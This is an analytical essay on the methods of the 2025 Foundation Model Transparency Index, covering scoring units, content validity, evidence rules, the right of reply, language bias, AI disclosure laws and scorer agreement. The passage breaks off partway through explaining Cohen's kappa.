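Naming the supplier is useful because it tells a journalist or regulator whom to ask. But the scoring notes are looser than the general rule. A developer has to explain what information it lacks on energy, carbon and water, and why, but for the treatment of data workers it only has to disclose that it is "not aware of data laborer practices". A company that never asks its contractors what they pay data workers can get the same point as one that finds out and publishes the wages.

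IBM's answers about usage show how broadly the exception can apply. IBM earned three points by saying that it had no access to outside customers' usage data for Granite, including data from watsonx.ai, "even though watsonx.ai is owned and operated by IBM". IBM's own terms and conditions, rather than an outside supplier, prevented access.

IBM has a reasonable defense, since business customers may not want their supplier to see what they do with a model, and the terms protect them. But one of the three indicators covers only the amount of usage, and a monthly total of queries would not reveal what any customer had typed. IBM also appears to have some of this information. In the same report, it lists watsonx.ai and Replicate, an outside platform, as its top channels "by tokens consumed" (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) and says that most watsonx.ai usage is in the United States.

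IBM earned ten of the 12 points for usage and impact in 2025. Five of those points were for saying it lacked the information, and a sixth was for saying it could not share details of government contracts without its customers' consent. The scorers rejected one such answer. When IBM said it had no usage data to identify its largest business customers, they pointed out that it could have ranked them by revenue.

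The scoring notes are stricter about IBM's boundaries on another indicator, whether a third party can access the training data. The third party has to be financially independent of the developer, so access for Red Hat, which IBM owns, would not be enough. The point therefore depended on access for Schellman, an outside auditor. Had the team applied the same principle to usage data, it would have treated watsonx.ai as part of IBM, and IBM could not have earned points by saying that the platform's data was out of its reach.

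### A consistent unit

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by stating four things before scoring begins:

- **The entity.** This is the company or project responsible for the answers, including any subsidiaries and services that count as part of it.
- **The model version.** "Granite 3.3 8B Instruct" is specific enough, but "Claude 4" is not. Information about an earlier version should count only if the developer explains why it still holds.
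- **The date.** Only information that was public on that day counts, and it describes the model and services as they were then.
- **The rule for parts supplied by others.** It should set out what a developer has to disclose when a supplier holds the information, and whether naming the supplier earns a point.

When a developer only names the supplier that holds the information, a separate mark such as "held by supplier" would be better than a full point. Readers could then distinguish a developer that published its energy use from one that named the owner of the data center.

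Under these rules, IBM would lose the three points for usage data unless it published figures for watsonx.ai. It would also have to provide risk results for Granite 3.3 or explain why the ones for 3.0 still applied. The evaluator could give whistleblower protection and the other company-wide indicators their own subtotal, which would not need to be recalculated each time IBM released another Granite model.

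## Do the items capture what people need to know?

Evaluators can define exactly what they are scoring and still ask for the wrong information. In 2025, AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer each earned an FMTI point for disclosing an organizational chart of the teams behind their flagship models. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide from the non-profit Partnership on AI, warns companies that readers are "unlikely to find long descriptions of internal company structures to be material". It suggests they explain who is accountable for each area of AI risk.

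This disagreement is about content validity, the degree to which the indicators cover what matters about the construct and nothing else. An index can leave out something people need or give points for something hardly anyone uses. The easiest way to check for both problems is to start with a decision somebody has to make.

### Five readers and their decisions

| Reader | Decision | Information needed | Closest 2025 indicator |
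|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Whether to build a product on a model | How the developer updates and retires versions | Versioning protocol |
| Safety researcher | Whether to rely on a developer's finding that its safeguards work | The code and prompts for the tests | External reproducibility of mitigations evaluation |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate a developer | What has gone wrong with its model | Security incident reporting protocol |
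| Investor | Whether to put money into a developer | Costs, revenue and legal liabilities | Model cost |
| Author | Whether to make a copyright claim | Whether the developer trained on the author's book | Public datasets; licensed data sources |

The versioning indicator suits business customers well. At least six companies, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no versioning protocol in 2025, so customers can use the indicator to tell suppliers apart. The reproducibility indicator also covers useful information, although no company earned the point for it.

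It is less clear whether the indicator covers what a regulator needs to know. Its name refers to a reporting protocol, but Wan and colleagues define it by asking whether the developer discloses major security incidents. A regulator needs to know about the incidents, and a company could publish a detailed protocol without listing any. Regulators can also often demand information privately, which an author or a data worker can't do.

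Investors get part of what they need from the two companies that disclosed a model's cost. IBM put Granite 3 8B at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. Writer's estimate of $7–8 million includes about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. Writer gave no figure for data, so investors can't tell whether it spent nothing on data or left that spending out.

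Wan and colleagues consider a model's cost essential for working out whether it pays for itself. But that calculation also requires the model's revenue, which none of the 100 indicators covers. None covers lawsuits against the developer either.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors. The FMTI would give limited help to an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book. If the developer names a public dataset that anyone can search, the author can look for the book there. If the developer got the book some other way, the name of its largest dataset won't help. The indicators are more useful to people who run websites, because one of them covers the name of the developer's web crawler and how to opt out of it.

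### Material information

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should decide whom a report is for before they decide what to put in it, and then concentrate on material information. In formal corporate reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's main users. Benchmark results, for example, may be useful to AI researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers.

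Both writers have a stake in the subject. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which wrote the disclosure recommendations their article promotes, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the organization. Their definition of materiality, however, comes from existing reporting standards.

Those standards distinguish financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns people who want to know how a company affects workers, society or the environment. IBM's $10 million is probably too small to matter to IBM's shareholders, but a similar sum could matter a great deal to someone investing in a start-up. A fact can also be material in only one of the two senses. The wages of a few hundred data workers might make no difference to either investor but would be highly material to a labor campaigner.

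Partnership on AI also rates how useful eight kinds of report are to six audiences. It lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as primary audiences for model and system cards, but not investors or civil society groups. The primary audiences for financial filings are investors, regulators and insurers. No kind of report has all six as primary audiences. The organization calls this a general analysis and cites no survey, but it gives some reason to doubt that one list of 100 questions can serve everyone equally well.

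Even for investors, whose needs regulators have been debating for decades, people disagree about what companies should disclose. An advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted companies to report on their use of AI and on any board oversight of it. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), SEC Chair Paul Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce both signaled that they saw no need for specific guidance. Atkins said the question was whether existing rules already gave investors material information. On the other side, SSRC's *New Policy Note Proposes Framework for AI Governance* describes a proposal from the AI Disclosures Project for a permanent AI section in annual reports and a dedicated way to report AI incidents. (These proposals apply to listed companies that use AI, as well as to those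 that develop it.)

Materiality is also hard to combine with a fixed list of indicators. Reporting standards tell companies to leave out immaterial information, because too much detail can make the important information hard to find. The FMTI gives a point for each of its 100 disclosures whether or not the information is material for that company.

The fixed list has an important advantage over a materiality rule, however, which lets the company make the first judgment about what readers need. The company has an obvious motive to decide that an embarrassing fact is immaterial. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using materiality to choose the questions and then asking every company the same ones.

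### How the FMTI team chose its questions

The team drew the original indicators from research on transparency in AI and other digital technologies. For the 2025 edition, it reviewed newer research, changes in the industry and its own experience with the first two editions. It also aligned the questions on training data with the EU AI Office's template, which developers must use to publicly summarize their training data under the AI Act.

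Bommasani and colleagues list five members of the advisory board: the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the law professor Daniel E. Ho, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a non-profit that develops public evaluations of AI. Wan and colleagues also thank Ben Brooks, Nathan Lambert and Stephen Casper for reviewing the 2025 indicators. The team therefore consulted at least one critic, as Lambert had co-written EleutherAI's critique of the first edition.

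The companies also influenced the questions. The team says that, "based in part on dialogue with companies", it narrowed some questions to a company's five largest data sources and gave credit to companies that lack information. Consulting companies is useful because they know which records they keep, but they also have an interest in easier questions.

This process is good at producing questions that experts find important and companies can answer, but it reveals less about what other people would do with the answers. Wan and colleagues describe no survey of business customers, investors, data workers or authors, and none of the named reviewers appears to have represented any of these groups.

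Partnership on AI came closer to asking users. It based its draft on discussions with investors, companies, civil society organizations and academics, but the draft is a guide to reporting, not an evaluation. It also reviewed the formal reports of 50 of the world's largest companies, but did not test what readers did with the information. Its *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever* calls for more consistent and comparable information that helps people make decisions.

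No evaluation of AI developers' transparency appears to have based its indicators on a survey of users or tested whether a disclosure changes a decision. The claim that the FMTI's indicators capture what people need to know therefore rests on expert judgment. This is a reasonable place to start, but much weaker evidence than watching people use the information.

### Rewording weak questions

Evaluators can repair a weak question by requiring more specific answers. The capabilities indicator used to accept even very general descriptions, but Wan and colleagues decided that some passing answers were useless. They give "text generation" as an example of a description that is too broad. Every language model generates text, so a customer would learn nothing from it.

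The 2025 version requires a list of capabilities that the company "specifically optimized for during post-training", the stage of training after a model's main run on huge amounts of data. Seven of the 13 companies passed. The others tended to list their models' strengths without making clear whether they had deliberately trained for them.

This is an improvement, because a vague answer no longer earns the point. But the new question covers what the company was trying to achieve, while a customer mostly wants to know what the model does well. A developer can aim for good legal reasoning and fail, or train a model for programming and find that it has also become good at hacking. The indicator is therefore most useful alongside the separate one on test results.

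An evaluator can catch a question like the old one by taking the vaguest answer that would pass and checking whether it would be equally true of a competitor's model. If so, the question needs rewriting.

A clearly worded item can still miss what people need to know. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) includes an indicator for the size of the training data, with a note requiring suitable units and at least one significant figure. IBM answered "2.5 trillion tokens" and got the point. Two scorers would be very unlikely to disagree about this. A researcher could use the figure to estimate how much computing the training needed, but an author could not use it to find out whether IBM trained on a particular book.

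Other questions are unfair to some companies. One 2023 indicator was whether a developer had disclosed a summary of government inquiries about its model. EleutherAI's writers objected that a developer with no inquiries would score zero unless it said it had none, and that disclosing an inquiry might sometimes be illegal. The 2025 list has no such indicator. The team could instead have asked for the number of inquiries the company may legally disclose, and accepted zero as an answer. Journalists would probably find that number useful.

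### Only the five largest

At least 19 of the 2025 indicators, ten of them about training data, cover only a company's five largest data sources, distribution channels, products, customers or contracts. Wan and colleagues made this change because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, and they hoped to learn about the most important cases. They were lenient about how companies identified the five largest.

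How much the public learns from five sources depends on how concentrated the data is. If a company has *n* sources and *v*₁ is the volume of the largest, *v*₂ the next largest and so on, the top five make up this share of the total:

*C* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₅) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ).

Three invented companies could all get the same point:

| The company's data sources | Share from the top five |
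|---|---|
| Five sources | 100% |
| 100 sources, with the second half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and so on | 44% |
| 100 sources of equal size | 5% |

An evaluator could fix most of this by also asking how many sources there are and what share of the data comes from the five largest. The company could give both figures without naming more suppliers.

The volume of data can also be a poor measure of its importance. Companies often pay people to write or review examples that teach a model how to handle dangerous requests, and that data may be tiny compared with a copy of the web. The indicator on labor practices won't cover the people who read the most disturbing material if they work for a company's sixth-largest supplier.

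The limit makes more sense for customers than for datasets. An investor who worries that a developer depends too heavily on a few customers would want to know about the largest ones, and the sixth is unlikely to matter much. But to an author, having their work in the sixth-largest dataset matters just as much as having it in the largest.

Narrowing the questions did not lead many companies to answer them, at least on licensing. Only IBM disclosed the licensed data sources for its flagship model, even though news organizations had widely reported licensing deals at other developers. The limit therefore reduced what the FMTI could show about an open company without producing much disclosure from the others.

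### Asking a panel which questions are essential

Evaluators don't have to rely on their own judgment about which indicators matter. In 1975, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published a simple method for checking the content of employment tests, and it would work for a transparency index too:

1. Choose a panel of people who know the subject. For an index that is meant to help business customers, these might be ten people who buy AI models for their companies.
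2. Tell them what decision the information is for. "Essential for choosing a supplier" is a much clearer standard than "important".
3. Have each person independently rate every indicator as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary.
4. Count the people who chose "essential" and calculate the content validity ratio for each indicator.
5. Compare the ratio with the minimum for a panel of that size, and remove or reconsider any indicator that falls short.

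If *N* is the number of people on the panel and *n* is the number who call an indicator essential, the ratio is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the indicator essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Suppose eight of the ten buyers consider the versioning protocol essential. The ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. Lawshe's published minimum for a panel of ten is 0.62, so the indicator narrowly fails despite 80% support. With nine votes, the ratio would be 0.8 and the indicator would pass.

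The minimum makes it unlikely that an item will pass by chance. If ten people decided by tossing coins, at least eight would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time (56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes). Lawshe wanted this figure to be no more than about 5%, so the minimum for ten people is nine. At least nine would choose "essential" only 1.1% of the time, so if the panel tossed coins for all 100 indicators, about one would pass.

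Small panels need near-total agreement. For a panel of five, the size of the FMTI's advisory board, Lawshe's minimum ratio is 0.99, so one member's disagreement is enough to reject an indicator. If the ratio is just below the minimum, the information may still be useful, which is a reason to talk to the panel and perhaps recruit more people.

The choice of panel can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose that two panels rate the indicator on data workers' pay and conditions, with these invented results:

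| Panel | Members | "Essential" votes | Ratio | Lawshe's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor campaigners | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Business customers | 10 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.62 |
| Both groups together | 20 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

The combined panel would reject an indicator that every labor campaigner considers essential. If the evaluator recruited more business customers, the ratio would probably fall further, even though the indicator and the campaigners' needs had not changed.

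It would therefore be better to run a separate panel for each audience and publish all the results. An evaluator could keep any indicator that at least one audience considers essential and label it by audience. Investors and campaigners could then look at the indicators that matter to them without agreeing on a single list.

Lawshe's method has two limits that an evaluator would need to address separately. Panel members can vote only on the indicators they are given, so investors could not point out that the list lacks a question about revenue. To find such gaps, evaluators should interview people about their decisions before drafting any indicators. People can also be wrong about what they need. A buyer might call a model's full list of test results essential and then choose a supplier on price.

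### Questions that every company passes or fails

In 2025, all 13 companies earned the points for publishing a change log, publishing terms of use, describing who may use the model and describing what they may use it for. No company earned the points for reporting train-test overlap (test questions that were also in the training data) or for letting outsiders reproduce the tests of its safeguards.

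Six of the indicators can't separate one company from another, because each is passed by all companies or by none. Removing them would take four points off every company's total and leave the ranking unchanged.

Exams are meant to distinguish between candidates, so their designers often drop questions that don't. An index that people also use to monitor an industry has good reasons to keep such questions.

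Train-test overlap is a strong example. A developer has both the training data and the test questions, so it can measure the overlap far more easily than anyone else. The 2025 edition found that no developer disclosed it, which is one of the edition's more useful findings because it gives lawmakers a specific disclosure to consider requiring.

When every company fails an item, an evaluator should find out why. Companies may be withholding the information, or the item may be unreasonable. For instance, a company could have a security reason not to publish every prompt it used to attack its own safeguards. In that case, it might be better to ask whether the company has given the prompts to an independent tester.

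Dropping a question because nobody passes it can hide a serious problem. Stanford HAI had given redress for consumers as one reason for the index, but Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten companies in the first edition offered users a way to seek it. The 2025 edition replaced most of the questions about a model's impact with ones about its products and users, and none of its 100 indicators covers redress. Partnership on AI, by contrast, says companies should consider reporting on complaints and remedies. Nothing in the FMTI's results suggests that consumers need this information less than they did in 2023.

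Indicators that every company passes are less informative, partly because companies have their own reasons to publish the documents. Terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, and a change log makes its model easier for customers to use. But it would be important to know if a company stopped publishing either one, and the index would not show this if the team had removed the question. A sensible compromise is to report these points separately as a minimum standard, so that they don't make a secretive company look more forthcoming. xAI, for example, earned four of its 14 points on indicators that every other company also passed.

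### Testing disclosures on readers

The most direct way to check an indicator is to give people a disclosure and see whether they can use it to answer the question it should settle. Evaluators could start with two disclosures that the FMTI's scorers judged differently in 2025. OpenAI earned the point for its policy on keeping and deleting user data, but Anthropic did not, because it left unclear what a deletion request means for data it is already using to train a model.

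An evaluator could remove the company names from the policies, give each policy to 100 ordinary users, and ask them all the same question: if you ask this company to delete your chats, what happens to any copies in its training data? The options would include "I can't tell", and the evaluator would confirm the right answer with each company beforehand.

Suppose that 60 of the people who read OpenAI's policy answer correctly, compared with 35 of those who read Anthropic's. The difference is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

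√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.068.

That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38 points, which would be good evidence that the indicator captures a difference that matters to readers. If the two groups did equally well, the scorers might be rewarding a distinction that only specialists notice. A third group that read neither policy would show how many people could guess the answer.

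Readers can understand a disclosure and still be unable to use it. IBM's answer on risk tests gives Granite's scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception, 0.86 for violence and 0.81 for leaking personal information, and explains that a high score is good. Most readers could work out that the model did worst on personal information. But a school would struggle to decide whether to use it as a tutor, because the scores alone don't show how often it would leak a pupil's details or how its competitors compare. Partnership on AI similarly says that decision-makers often need numbers together with their context.

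Evaluators could test this by asking people to make a choice. For example, they could give business buyers a task that needs the same model version for two years, and descriptions of two models, only one of which will remain available that long. Half the buyers would also see the developers' versioning protocols. If those buyers chose the suitable model much more often than the others, the disclosure would be useful. Information that confirms a good decision is also valuable, so evaluators should not count only the buyers who changed their minds.

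These tests would help to settle one of the main arguments about the index. EleutherAI's writers predicted that large companies would hire staff to address every item on the list in documents of little value to anyone. Wan and colleagues observed that almost every disclosure in IBM's 2025 report follows the format of the sample answers that the team had provided. That could be a sign that IBM was writing for the scorers, or it could simply mean that the samples helped the company to give clear and complete answers. Readers' results would be better evidence than the format. (Whether the answers are true is a separate matter.)

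Testing all 100 indicators this way would be expensive, and members of the public are the wrong testers for some of them. The right test for indicators on reproducibility is for researchers to try to repeat the work, perhaps starting with the capabilities evaluations from AI21 Labs and IBM.

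## Are all developers assessed on the same evidence and terms?

Two companies can face the same questions under very different conditions. For the 2025 FMTI, IBM had four weeks to write its answers and received a sample answer for each question. Midjourney wrote no report, so the FMTI team looked for documents it had published for other purposes and scored those. IBM got 95 points and Midjourney got 14. IBM clearly discloses more, but some of that gap may come from how the team collected the evidence.

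### What counts as evidence

An evidence rule says which sources may count towards a score, and up to what date. The choice of rule affects what a score means. Suppose that an evaluator wants to know whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train its model:

| Evidence rule | What a point means | What a zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Anyone could have looked up the figure by the cut-off date | The evaluator found no figure, perhaps because the search missed it |
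| Reports that companies write and publish | The company has told the public, possibly for the first time | The company withheld the figure, doesn't have it or overlooked its own documents |
| Confidential answers to the evaluator | The company told the evaluator, but readers can't see the figure | The company would not tell even the evaluator, or doesn't know |
| Filings that only a regulator sees | The regulator has the figure, if the evaluator can confirm the filing | The company did not file it, perhaps because no law required it to |

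Only the first two rules measure transparency in the FMTI's sense, which is about public information. If a company showed Stanford its electricity bills in confidence, the public would learn nothing.

An evaluator could still use confidential answers to check whether a company's public claims are true. They would also suit an index for business customers, since some companies told the FMTI team in 2024 that they share much more with their customers than they can publish. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that counting only public information leaves out disclosures to customers and governments, and that giving credit for them might encourage companies to make more. A separate score would be best for this, because a combined score would not show how much the public knows.

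When the team prepares a report for a company, it uses only the company's own publications, including its publicly available reports to regulators. It excludes news stories because the company may not have confirmed them.

### From searching to asking

In 2024, the FMTI team replaced its own search with company reports, mainly because a search can miss information, documents written for other readers often address an indicator only indirectly, and searching takes a lot of work.

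The new information in those reports raised the average score by 14.2 points, from about 44 to 58. But the effect varied widely between companies. OpenAI disclosed something new on one indicator, while new information accounted for about half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a missing report by adding 14 points to a company's score.

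Relying on companies' own reports also has a weakness. In 2023, the team sometimes gave points for information that the companies themselves didn't think was good enough. When companies left such information out of their 2024 reports, they scored zero for it. The most complete method would be to search for information on every company and ask each one for a report.

In 2025, the team used one method for some companies and the other for the rest. Other evaluators also depend on companies' cooperation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for the first time.

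### A gap of 29 points

The published scores give these averages:

| Who prepared the report | Companies | Total points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 7 | 379 | 54.1 |
| The FMTI team | 6 | 150 | 25.0 |

Wan and colleagues accept two explanations for the gap. Companies that write reports can disclose things that nobody could have found by searching. They may also be more open in the first place, which could be why they agreed to write a report.

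The first explanation is especially plausible for the upstream indicators, which cover data, computing and other inputs. On 59% of them, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Few companies would publish an organizational chart of their AI teams unless somebody asked. (IBM earned every upstream point, however, so part of the 59% reflects one unusually open company.)

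Companies that write reports also know they can earn some points, as IBM did, by stating that something doesn't apply or that they lack the information. Companies rarely publish such statements unprompted, so the team would have had little chance of finding any from Midjourney or xAI.

To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that companies can satisfy only by releasing something the team could have found, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 points out of six, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log. On the other four indicators, companies that wrote reports averaged 65% and the others about 38%, a difference of roughly 27 percentage points.

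That is nearly as large as the overall gap, which suggests that the companies themselves differ and that writing a report made little difference. But four indicators are far too few to settle this, and two of them concern the release of weights and code, which depends heavily on a company's business strategy. The 2024 results suggest that writing a report did matter. If it again added about 14 points in 2025, it would explain about half of the gap.

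Whatever its cause, the gap is arguably fair to a company that ignores everybody, because refusing to answer questions about transparency is not transparent. But a company could publish a great deal and still decline to fill in one academic team's questionnaire. Anthropic did not write a report, and it still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did. An evaluator who wants to reward cooperation should report cooperation separately.

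### Scoring companies before and after they report

The FMTI team could separate the two explanations by scoring each participating company twice. It would choose a cut-off date before sending any invitations, search for what every company had published by then, and score it. The companies that agreed to take part would then write their reports, and the team would score those companies again. Ideally, the second pair of scorers would not know the first scores.

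Let *B* be the average score from the search and *A* the average score after the reports. The subscript *p* stands for companies that take part and *n* for those that don't. The gap then splits into two parts:

*A*ₚ − *B*ₙ = (*A*ₚ − *B*ₚ) + (*B*ₚ − *B*ₙ).

The first part is the effect of writing a report, and the second is how much the two groups already differed. For example, suppose the seven companies that wrote reports in 2025 would have averaged 42 points from a search alone. Writing reports would then account for 12 points of the gap (54 − 42), and existing differences for the other 17 (42 − 25).

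Publishing both scores would also let readers compare all 13 companies on the same evidence, using the search scores. The second scores would show which companies disclosed more when asked.

This design would not show what xAI or Midjourney would have gained from writing a report. Companies that expect an invitation might also hold information back until after the search to show a bigger improvement. And the team would have to search for information on every company, although it asked companies to report partly to avoid that work.

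Labeling each point by whether the information was already public would take less work. The team did this in 2024, which is how it arrived at 14.2 points, but Wan and colleagues don't give this breakdown for 2025. The labels would slightly understate the effect of a report, because some public information is so obscure that a search would miss it.

### The right of reply

The effect of letting companies respond to their provisional scores has changed a great deal.

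In 2023, all ten companies responded and eight contested some of their scores. On average, those eight challenged 8.75 scores each and gained 1.25 points, so about one challenge in seven succeeded. They had two weeks and could use only information that had been public by September 15, that edition's cut-off date.

In 2025, companies could also change what they disclosed, and the average gain rose to 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19, which means it went from 47 to 66. (A few of the changes came from the team applying its criteria more consistently across companies.)

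The average change of 9.71 points probably doesn't cover all 13 companies. Scores change by whole points, and 13 whole numbers can't average 9.71, but seven can (68 ÷ 7 ≈ 9.71). If those were the seven companies that wrote their own reports, their average score before the reply stage was about 44. The team offered all 13 companies the same right to reply, but those that had already assigned staff to the project were probably better able to use it. Of the six that had not written reports, Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as having engaged at this stage. Those two averaged 39, while the other four averaged 18. As with the reports, replying may have helped, or more open companies may have been more likely to reply.

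A right of reply is essential when a low score can damage a company's reputation, but it tends to push scores up because companies have no reason to report points they were wrongly given when they challenge points they were wrongly denied. Suppose scorers wrongly deny a company five points and wrongly give it five others. Its total is correct by luck, but after a successful reply it is five points too high. Evaluators could reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of the points they awarded, both for companies that reply and for those that don't.

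### Deadlines and languages

Companies that agreed to write reports in 2025 had four weeks and could ask for two more. This is probably enough time for a small company where a few people know all the answers, but it is harder for a large one. In 2024, companies told the team that getting lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a disclosure was a major obstacle. A zero can therefore mean that a company refused to disclose something or that it ran out of time. Companies can make the reason clearer in their reports. For example, Amazon stated that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30.

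The cut-off date for evidence matters too. Stanford HAI notes that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 very late, and that British lawmakers criticized the delay. With an early enough cut-off, Google would have received no credit for either document. Wan and colleagues give the months for each stage of the 2025 edition, but no cut-off date like the one in 2023. Information that a company published in August 2025 might therefore have counted only if the company mentioned it in its reply.

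Language is another possible source of unfairness. The whole FMTI team is based in the United States. A Chinese-speaking member did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which is more than many evaluators would do. Even so, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that searching Google in English may have made some information from foreign companies harder to find. The team's AI search agent found extra downstream information on 14 indicators for Alibaba, compared with three for Midjourney. (It also found extra information on 12 for the French company Mistral and only five for DeepSeek, so Chinese documents can't be the whole explanation.)

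Some indicators may also suit American companies better. One covers whether a developer coordinates with government bodies after releasing a model. Wan and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may do this in ways the team had not considered.

They report that American companies score higher on average than companies from elsewhere. But six of the nine American companies wrote their own reports, compared with one of the four others. Splitting the published scores by who prepared the report changes the result:

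| | American companies | Companies from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Company wrote the report | 52.2 (six companies) | 66.0 (AI21 Labs) |
| FMTI team prepared the report | 24.7 (three companies) | 25.3 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral) |
| All companies | 43.0 | 35.5 |

Companies from outside the United States did better in both groups but worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. The 7.5-point American lead could therefore come entirely from the mix of evidence. This doesn't show that foreign companies are more transparent, because AI21 Labs is the only foreign company that wrote a report and the difference in the other group is tiny. The mix of evidence also affects comparisons over time, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

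### Companies that declined

Ten of the companies that the team contacted in 2025 received no score, but Wan and colleagues name only nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not respond, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

One company said its team was too busy. The top three companies all focus on business customers, which casts doubt on the objection that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that serve businesses. In 2024, some companies said they had agreed to take part because their customers wanted to know how transparent they were.

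Declining had very different consequences for xAI and Microsoft. The team decided that xAI was too important to leave out and gave it a public score of 14. Microsoft, which had written a report in 2024, received no score. A company that expects to do badly can therefore avoid embarrassment by declining, unless the team scores it anyway.

This may also make the industry look more transparent than it is. Companies whose reports the team prepared scored 25 on average. If the ten missing companies had each scored 25, the overall average would have been about 34 instead of 41, though they might have scored higher.

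The simplest solution is for the evaluator to decide which companies to score before inviting any, and then score every one. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should at least publish the list in advance, so that companies know whether declining would spare them a score and readers know that the evaluator didn't choose its targets after seeing who refused.

### What the law makes public

Laws can put companies on more equal terms, because a legal duty applies to a company whether or not it wants to help evaluators. But much of the information that new AI laws require goes only to regulators or customers.

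The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the same as foundation models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, and give information to businesses that build on their models, but they don't have to publish either. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation.

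California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model of this kind. Reports of safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act also requires public frameworks and incident reports to the state. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, covers the deadlines and status of both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

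| Law | Information for the public | Information for regulators or customers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation; guidance for businesses that build on the model; reports of serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, penalties in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new advanced model | Incident reports, usually within 15 days; assessments of risks from models used inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
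| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The training data summary required by the EU AI Act should make the biggest difference to the FMTI, whose questions on training data follow the summary's official template. But the effect will be delayed, because developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. All 13 flagship models in the FMTI's 2025 edition came out before that cutoff.

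It is too early to tell from the scores whether the Code of Practice has helped. Companies that had signed at least part of it averaged 45.0 points in 2025, while those that had not averaged 33.8. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code caused this gap, because it appeared partway through their work. Part of the gap also comes from the mix of evidence, since signatories led by about eight points among companies that wrote their own reports and by only two among the rest.

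The state laws could also create a new imbalance. Both states require only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, so the requirement probably won't cover Writer or AI21 Labs. Evaluators will find more documents about large companies without those companies' help, while small companies will still have to volunteer the information. Legally required documents are still worth considering, since the public can read them whatever the company's motive. But an evaluator who wants to know which companies are willing to disclose information should count voluntary disclosures separately.

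Private filings shouldn't count as public disclosure. Suppose one developer sends California a detailed account of a safety incident and another has no incidents to report. If neither says anything in public, both should score zero for public disclosure of incidents, because outsiders can't tell them apart. As with government inquiries, an evaluator could ask for the number of incidents and accept "none" as an answer.

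### A checklist for comparable terms

An evaluator who wants to compare companies fairly should do the following:

1. Set one cut-off date before inviting any company. If companies can add information later, publish their scores both before and after they do so.
2. Give every company the same notice, including the full list of questions, the sample answers and the number of weeks it has to respond. Send these to companies that are unlikely to write a report as well.
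3. Search the same types of source for every company, even those that write their own reports. Keep confidential answers and private regulatory filings out of the public score.
4. Have a fluent reader search in each language in which the company publishes important documents, and record how many hours the search took.
5. Give every company the same time to reply and the same right to add information. Recheck some of the points that nobody has challenged, and publish the change in each company's score.

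## How much do scores depend on the scorers and the arithmetic?

Even when every company answers the same questions on the same terms, different scorers might award different points, and adding the points differently would change the totals. In the 2025 FMTI, the choice of scorers and arithmetic makes little difference to the top and bottom of the ranking but a lot of difference to the middle.

### How often two scorers agreed

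The two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time in 2025, the highest rate of any edition. Wan and colleagues report 85.2% for 2023 and 85.3% for 2024. The sample answers the team sent out in 2025 may explain some of the improvement, since an answer in a standard format is easier to mark.

A percentage like this makes scorers look better than they are, because two people who marked at random would also agree quite often. Suppose that each of them awarded a point on 36% of the questions without reading the answers. They would both award a point 13% of the time and both withhold it 41% of the time, so they would agree on 54% of the marks. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

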